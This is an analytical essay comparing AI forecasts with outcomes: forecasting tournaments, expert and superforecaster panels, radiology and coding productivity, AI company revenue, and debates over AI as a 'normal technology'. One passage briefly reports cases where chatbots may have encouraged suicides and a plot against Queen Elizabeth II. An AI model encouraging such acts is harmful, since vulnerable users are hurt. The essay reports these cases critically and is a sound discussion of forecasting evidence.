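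Scott Alexander reviewed the evidence in mid-2026 in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The forecasting site Metaculus scores people and bots on a common scale. Alexander extended the trend for standard AI models to July and added nine months of progress, to allow for software that guides a model through its research. This put the best bots at about 31 and the top professional forecasters at 36. Bots were gaining 0.9 points a month, which would close the gap in

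5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 5.6 months,

or around the end of 2026.

Results were similar when bots and humans competed directly. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans finished first and second and a bot third. Another bot from the same company beat every human in a tournament about finance. Alexander concluded that the best humans and the best bots were too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans elsewhere.

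*AI is Not Normal Technology* considers Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction already on its way to being false. That is premature, because they would expect a tie if humans and bots had both reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. But if there is such a limit, the bots' improvement should slow as they approach it. If they instead keep gaining 0.9 points a month, they will be almost six points ahead of the professionals by July 2027. Alexander disagrees with most of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but calls this prediction "a great test case", and he expects a decisive answer within two years.

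Narayanan and Kapoor allow the humans "simple automated tools". If those tools came to include an AI forecaster, people could match AI by copying its answers, which would spoil the test. Something similar happened in chess. The former world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer from 1998, but according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human no longer added anything by about 2013.

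### Persuasion when agreeing is costly

The prediction about persuasion covers only acts against a person's own interests, a condition critics often overlook. The 2026 critique cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But participants gave up nothing by changing their minds in an online debate. Google DeepMind's tests of dangerous capabilities came slightly closer to testing the prediction, since some asked participants to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people often give to charity anyway.

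The critique also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged in a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are good reasons to worry about vulnerable users, but they don't settle the prediction, which compares AI with skilled human persuaders. Fraudsters and cult leaders have also talked many people into ruin. A fair experiment would have to let both AI and humans try to talk people into something harmful, which no ethics committee is likely to approve, so the prediction may stay unresolved for a long time.

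### What research agents could not do

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion need AI to do open-ended research, in which nobody has specified exactly what counts as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this as follows:

1. They found two teams of researchers who had submitted papers to a leading AI conference but had not yet made them public.
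2. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, extra computing power and access to the internet.
3. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. It proposed sensible directions, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half its budget. It also asked other AI systems to review its drafts dozens of times. They never recommended acceptance, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

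Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Narayanan was also one of the researchers, so both writers of the 2025 essay had some stake in the result. Nobody gave a human expert the same six days, so the test can't show how the agent compares with a person working at that speed. Still, the papers were not close to acceptance. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

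The result is compatible with METR's report on Anthropic, which found faster progress on well-specified tasks. An agent doing the engineering can speed up a laboratory considerably while humans still choose the questions. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which agents built on older models beat human experts at AI research tasks over short periods but lost to them over longer ones. Companies have released stronger models since the experiment, so it is weak evidence about what agents can do now, let alone in 2027. In November Kapoor and colleagues still held that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, but said they would keep repeating the test.

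In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That looks overconfident after METR's report. They also said such improvement would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because many limits on AI's power are outside the AI system. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference in Seoul that their framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition is still important, because many of their opponents expect such a discontinuity.

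### Radiologists after Hinton

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology has since become a favourite example for the pluralists, and Kapoor used it on a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

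Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton gave his advice. That is growth of about 5% a year. One hospital group can't represent a whole profession, but radiologists have remained in short supply across the United States. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s and found plenty of work. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, patients would have waited longer for their results.

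Reading scans is only part of the job. Researchers who timed radiologists in Vancouver in the early 2010s found that they spent about 36% of their working time on it. The rest went on things like talking to other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. If a task takes up a share *s* of the work and AI makes it *k* times faster, one worker's output multiplies by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

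With *s* at 0.36, even instant reading would multiply each radiologist's output by only 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56. If demand for their work also grew by 56%, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

The radiology case is less clear-cut than pluralists sometimes suggest, because Hinton's forecast of AI's capabilities was also too early. By 2021 AI could match radiologists on particular tasks, but many products looked for a single problem, such as a stroke, and did worse in hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. The case therefore shows that a forecaster can overestimate both the technology and its effect on employment, but not what happens when AI can do the whole job and people are slow to let it. Hinton has withdrawn the advice, though he has said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

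### More code, fewer finished products

Programming is a better test of bottlenecks, because AI's ability to write code is no longer in doubt. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported the findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

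The formula for radiologists can also be used in reverse, to estimate a task's share of the work. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster and releases rise by a factor of 1.3, coding must account for about 36% of the work of producing a release. (The match with the figure for radiologists is a coincidence.) On this simple model, even free and instant code would raise releases by no more than 56% unless design, testing, approval and support also became faster.

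Other explanations for the gap are possible. Programmers with AI may make many small changes that don't bring a release closer, in which case the 180% overstates the gain. They may also be improving existing products in ways that a count of releases leaves out. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical gap is probably smaller. But the lack of extra downloads suggests that people's limited time to try new software is a constraint too.

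*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) reported a more favourable result. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not have to undo a larger share of them. The order from management may have mattered as much as the software, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that organisations have to change before they benefit. But the result also shows that a determined company can change quickly.

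### Sales that are growing very fast

Revenue growth is the hardest evidence to reconcile with predictions of slow adoption. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to *Fortune*'s account of its securities filing. More than a billion people now use AI. By comparison, electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American factories almost two decades after Edison opened his first power stations.

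Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that revenue measures what customers spend, and that a company may spend a lot on AI before it gets much out of it. Anthropic's sales are also tiny compared with the world economy. At $68 billion a year they come to about 0.06% of it. But that reply gets weaker as sales grow. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% over the previous quarter, and that was a slowdown. If it kept growing at that rate for two years, it would reach

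$68 billion × 1.47⁸ ≈ $1.5 trillion a year,

more than 1% of today's world output from one company. It probably won't grow that fast for so long, but companies don't spend such sums on tools that their staff have left on the shelf.

U.S. economic statistics still look normal. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in May 2026, pointed to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%. He also found rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate, though young programmers have done much worse. On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right that AI's abilities would far outpace its effects on the whole economy, but they underestimated how eagerly people and companies would start using it.

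### The chart with technological determinism in one corner

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University launched a non-profit research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Kapoor and colleagues explained its outlook with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks.

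| | Bottlenecks taken less seriously | Bottlenecks taken seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's potential taken seriously** | Technological determinism | STABL |
| **AI's potential taken less seriously** | — | Protecting existing institutions and professions |

Narayanan and Kapoor class many heads of AI companies as technological determinists because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks to adoption. They also include some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down.

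The label suits some AI company slogans but is unfair to several of the people it is applied to. The announcement's example is the prediction that a century of progress will fit into a few years, and it links to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei discusses bottlenecks at length, including slow experiments, missing data and human laws. He rejects an overnight transformation and estimates that AI could make biology progress about ten times faster. Ten may be far too high, but he reached it by thinking about bottlenecks. *AI 2027* likewise assumes that experiments would hold back its imaginary company. The chart does not distinguish people who never considered the bottlenecks from those who considered them and decided that they would be overcome.

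The critics fit the description of technological determinists even less well. People who campaign for a treaty to stop AI development believe that politics can control technology, at least before someone builds superintelligence, and are determinists only about what would happen afterwards.

The charge of determinism is still partly right. When Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take over AI development whether or not anyone thinks it should, he infers a political outcome from AI capabilities. Many AI-centric forecasts do the same in their later steps. "Determinist" is a reasonable description of those steps, but not of everyone who expects superintelligence soon.

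### What the two sides agreed on

The AI 2027 team and the two Princeton researchers get on better than the chart suggests. With help from Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, they wrote a joint statement, which the magazine *Asterisk* published in November 2025. They agreed on several points:

- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Most of today's tests will soon be too easy for AI, though it may still fail at some mundane tasks.
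- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI should not control critical systems.
- Governments need to understand what AI companies are doing, and audits and public reporting would help.
- A secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly meaning AI that can really do what people do, beyond passing tests. Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. This narrows the dispute considerably, because the AI 2027 team can accept that AI has spread slowly so far without giving up its forecast. Much now depends on whether strong AGI is close, which is a question about capability. That is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that people needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities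 develop.

The practical recommendations are modest, which is unsurprising given how much the people making them disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor think even these would be hard to carry out. If governments can't manage audits and public reporting, they are unlikely to manage an international pause.

### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that AI is a developing mind more thoroughly than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They compare large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which all reduce far more information than any person could handle to something people can use. A market turns the plans of millions of buyers and sellers into a price, and a bureaucracy turns complicated lives into categories on a form. A language model does something similar with a huge body of human writing. Farrell and Shalizi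 developed the idea with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which *Science* published in 2025.

In an earlier essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi argued that people have lived for centuries with vast, inhuman systems that nobody fully controls, such as markets and states. These systems have made people richer but also caused famines and wars. Societies learned to live with them by building other institutions, including courts, trade unions and elections. On this view, the useful questions about AI are whose knowledge it summarises, what it leaves out and who gains from it.

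Farrell and Shalizi add to the four stages by expecting AI to change how organisations gather knowledge and make decisions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe organisations adopting it as a tool. Measurements of adoption would miss this kind of change, because a government department might use AI for only 3% of its working hours and still change completely if those hours include every summary its minister reads.

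Farrell and Shalizi's comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions from existing writing better than it fits an agent that spends days running experiments. In the comparison's defense, bureaucracies also act, and pursue goals that no official chose. But they consist of people, who can leak, resign or refuse an order, and a team of AI agents may lack those checks. Farrell and Shalizi also make few forecasts that anyone could score, but they give forecasters more places to look for AI's effects, including some where the effects would not appear in test scores or sales figures.

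## AI specialists and generalist forecasters on the same questions

Aschenbrenner, the AI 2027 team, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly made predictions about different things, so a comparison of their records partly measures how hard their questions were. A fairer test gives AI specialists and generalists the same questions and deadlines. Several groups have run such tests since 2021, although their "specialists" range from leading professors to readers of an AI newsletter. The tests built on a much older study of political experts, in which people who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than the rest.

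### Hedgehogs and foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts the total at more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and that each expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

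The experts in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* barely beat a baseline that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. They did no better in their own fields than outside them. They did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than a simple rule that assumed recent trends would continue.

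The experts' style of thinking did make a difference. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and combine them, even when they conflict. Foxes scored better on both calibration and discrimination, and they learned more from surprises. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their view after an unexpected result, given what they had said beforehand. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs about 19%.

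An AI-centric worldview looks like a hedgehog's theory, since most of its forecasts depend on one variable. But Tetlock's hedgehogs included free-marketeers, socialists, environmental pessimists and technological optimists, so his result is about a way of thinking and can't show that any particular big idea is wrong. Some hedgehogs argued that their trends would prevail in the long run. Tetlock replied that their ideas contradicted each other, so only a few could be right. That is a good reason to distrust a hedgehog chosen at random, but it doesn't help decide which hedgehogs to believe.

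The foxes' advantage also disappeared when Tetlock averaged each group's forecasts. The hedgehogs' average was about as accurate as the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors cancelled out. Forecasters who share the same big idea would benefit less from averaging, since their errors would tend to be in the same direction. For example, if twenty people all base their predicted dates on computing power, averaging those dates does little to correct a shared mistake about computing power.

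Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios, which matters for anyone who forecasts by writing them. Tetlock asked experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, then split the question into detailed branches involving elections, referendums and recessions. The branch probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 for foxes. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

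The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had been hard on the experts by choosing difficult questions and offering only plausible answers, which raised the score of random guessing. Caplan argued that experts would have looked better if some questions had included absurd options. His objection explains much of why experts scored about the same as random guessing, but not why they did worse than a simple rule on the same questions.

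### How far generalists beat experts

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency launched a series of larger forecasting tournaments, which Tetlock's team entered as the Good Judgment Project. Each year the team called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Most were generalists, and they stayed accurate in later years. Many people came to believe that the superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%.

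The evidence that skilled forecasters beat experts is weaker than its fame suggests. For *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), two of the people who scored Asimov's and Clarke's predictions at Arb Research reviewed every study they could find. The forecasters' 30% advantage over analysts came from an algorithm that weighted and adjusted forecasts from a large pool of people, only a small part of them superforecasters. When the analysts and the outside forecasters both used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, had compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. A later review, IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, similarly found the best forecasters only slightly better than specialists.

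The Arb reviewers also suspected that expertise might be worth more in machine learning than in politics, though they gave this only a 40% probability. A contest that AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt started in 2021 soon provided some support. He asked several groups to predict scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that some scores were so high that forecasters had considered them very unlikely. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

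### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger comparison between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that helped others forecast better.

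By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions. The superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a clear gap on AI. These are the average probabilities each group had given to what happened.

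| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups did badly, and the experts did less badly. One way to measure the difference is to divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome, which gives ratios between about 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give

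2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65,

so the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading for much the same reasons, so these are closer to one surprise than to four. If all four had a single cause, the evidence would favour the experts by only about three to one.

The climate questions are another reason for caution, because both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. The specialists expected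 more progress than the generalists in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

Assuming no change and extending the current trend were both more accurate than the typical participant in either group. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat trend extrapolation. These two methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters tend to assume little change, which works well for most of world politics but worked badly for AI.

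Neither group seems to have noticed how fast spending on AI was growing. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares tournament forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, and experts, who included specialists in other risks, expected 6% to 20%. Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, growth of 10% a year multiplies spending by 1.6, while growth of 60% multiplies it by more than ten. Cotra had forecast the growth in spending quite well in 2020, so anyone who took her report seriously would have had a better starting point than most people in the tournament.

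### What AI enthusiasts expected of 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed a much narrower group. Around the end of 2024, it asked people to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025, and 421 answered. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or X posts. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

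| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
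| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record on benchmarks, especially RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the respondents had some help. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) points out that OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, during the survey, which is why two of the starting scores have a second figure. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median FrontierMath forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already below the actual score by the end of 2024. Most of the people whose FrontierMath forecasts looked so accurate answered after seeing the score jump from 2% to 24%.

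The respondents were much less accurate about effects. Revenue was almost twice what they expected. The survey's starting figure, which was four months out of date, caused some of that error but not most of it. Respondents often assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also expected far more Americans to call technology the country's biggest problem than did, in some cases because they thought job losses would alarm people.

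The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could give an amateur meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

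The most useful comparison for judging AI-centric worldviews is between members of the group who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. Those with shorter timelines predicted higher benchmark scores and were slightly less accurate, although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. People with long timelines don't necessarily expect low benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

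The result would be more informative if the two groups' views had differed more. About four-fifths of the "long timeline" respondents still expected machines to surpass humans by 2040, so the survey compared people who held a strong AI-centric view with people who mostly held a milder one. The survey gives no reason to trust someone who expects AGI in 2028 over someone who expects it in 2038 on questions about the next twelve months.

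### What the larger panels expected of mathematics

Surveys of established experts give a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, was about 2054, or about 29 years away. The website Live Science reported that in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found.

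These dates probably did not come from a worked-out view of AI. In the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Respondents to the later survey expected AI to solve a great mathematical problem seven years after that, although "every task" presumably includes mathematics. When the earlier survey's organisers asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2116. Publishing AI research gives people detailed knowledge of a small part of the field, but little practice at forecasting when advances will happen.

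The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect more careful forecasts. LEAP surveys the same people roughly every month and asks for their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Tetlock and Narayanan both co-wrote the paper.

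The LEAP experts were less cautious than the researchers of 2024, but their forecasts were still far too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, so the forecast a policymaker heard would have depended heavily on which expert they consulted.

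Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress. They also found few differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. If technical knowledge of AI were the main source of accuracy, one would expect computer scientists' forecasts to differ from economists'.

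By spring 2026, superforecasters had nearly caught up with experts in how important they expected AI to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with those from nine months earlier. Panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts raised their ratings by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39, leaving the two groups 0.17 apart. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, against 2030 for experts, and their median date for AGI was 2047 instead of 2050. Foxes in Tetlock's study also changed their minds more than hedgehogs did.

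AI specialists and generalist forecasters both still underestimated the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, but METR published a result of three hours and six minutes before the survey had closed.

### Todd's ranking

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared these forecasts and his own with 18 months of results. He ranked superforecasters and the public as the least accurate, because they expected the least progress. AI experts did better in his ranking but also expected too little. He thought the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much, and that anyone who read their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

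Strong evidence shows that most forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but had given only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He acknowledges that one forecast may turn out too high, a revenue rate of $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of the year.

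The favourable verdict on company leaders is much less secure. They didn't answer the panel's questions or give probabilities, so Todd had to rely on public statements. The leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress. Stretching a forecast by a factor of one to three would turn "within five years" into five to 15 years, which most people in the debate could accept. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders' boldest predictions put human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, so most of that period is still to come.

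Todd also points out that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. This counts against the view that fast progress must quickly show up in the whole economy. But it doesn't help rank the forecasters, because nearly all of them were right, and anyone who simply assumed no change would have been right too. AI use at work was harder to forecast. Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

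A better test of economic forecasts has begun. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public the same questions about the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If growth accelerates, their answers will show who expected it.

### Knowledge, worldview or a fast period

Anyone who usually expects fast progress will look skilful during a fast period. Todd writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often guessed halfway between them. Suppose the slow trend would multiply some ability by 8 in two years and the fast one by 64. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely might reasonably predict about 23, the geometric mean. If the fast trend continues, she will be too low by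 a factor of almost three on every question that depends on it, even though her reasoning was sound. Someone who had simply assumed the fast trend would look much better across all those questions because a single assumption turned out to be right.

The climate results suggest that some of the specialists' advantage came from a general optimism about their own technology, which happened to turn out right for AI. Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists suggests the same, since few people knew neural networks better and he was still too early. To separate skill from optimism, scorers would need a period of slower AI progress, to see whether the specialists noticed the slowdown in time.

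Some evidence also suggests that knowledge helped. Machine-learning researchers improved after a year of Steinhardt's contest while superforecasters did not, which is hard to explain by optimism alone. But the useful knowledge seems to have been fairly easy to learn. It was mostly the recent trends in spending and test scores and a reason to think they would continue. Superforecasters had closed most of the gap with experts by 2026 without becoming AI researchers, and trend extrapolation had beaten both groups in the 2022 tournament.

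The case for an AI-centric worldview rests mainly on comparisons between groups. Todd's LEAP forecast from August 2025, which was higher than most, had AI scoring 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025 and were right. People who had organised much of their thinking around AI were probably more willing to believe that a sudden jump in scores would last. However, the respondents had volunteered for a survey about AI progress and may have followed the results more closely than a busy economist, so greater knowledge could also explain their accuracy.

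Cotra, who came third of the 421, illustrates what such a forecaster gets right. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving half of them about an 80% chance and the other half about 20%. She graded them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and found that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, and AI systems had already earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. But she still knew of no AI that had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could run a child's birthday party. Dealing with caterers, late replies and seating plans takes a kind of reliability that the mathematics tests don't measure.

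Short-run accuracy has not settled the larger disagreement about risk. In the 2022 tournament, the average expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the average superforecaster gave 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. Participants who were more accurate on short-run questions were no more or less worried than the others.

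The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. One group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Each person spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two groups closer. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said the best question they found would close only about one point of the 25-point gap on average. Yet both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They disagreed mainly about how soon the danger would come and how well people and governments would respond, neither of which can be learned from benchmark scores.

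More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is about the share of adults in rich countries who work or are looking for work. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of that at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

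## Whether and how the past record applies to AI

American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electric motors, because people had to redesign machines, buildings and jobs around them. AI, unlike the motors, might be able to help with that kind of work, which is the main objection to using electricity, computers or the internet as a guide to how fast AI will change the world.

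### Could AI do the work of adoption?

Adoption is slow partly because a new machine usually does only part of a job. Automatic telephone exchanges worked in the 1890s, but the Bell System, which ran most of the American network, was still replacing manual switchboards in the 1970s. Operators did more than connect calls, so the company had to reorganise much of its business before it could do without them. A machine that could do everything an operator did could have replaced her without that reorganisation.

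The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* contrasts older prediction tools, which required hospitals to hold meetings, hire IT experts and train doctors, with chatbots, which a doctor can use by opening one and typing in a treatment plan. The team cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It concludes that the most aggressive adopters determine how quickly AI spreads, and that the most important of these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It argues that AI companies can quickly use their latest models for research, and that once they had superintelligence, they could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. The team concedes that factories and robots present more barriers.

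The doctors' use of chatbots is good evidence that people quickly adopt a general tool when they can check its answers. It is weaker evidence about whether people will hand over decisions, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still signs the prescription, and the patient can still sue.

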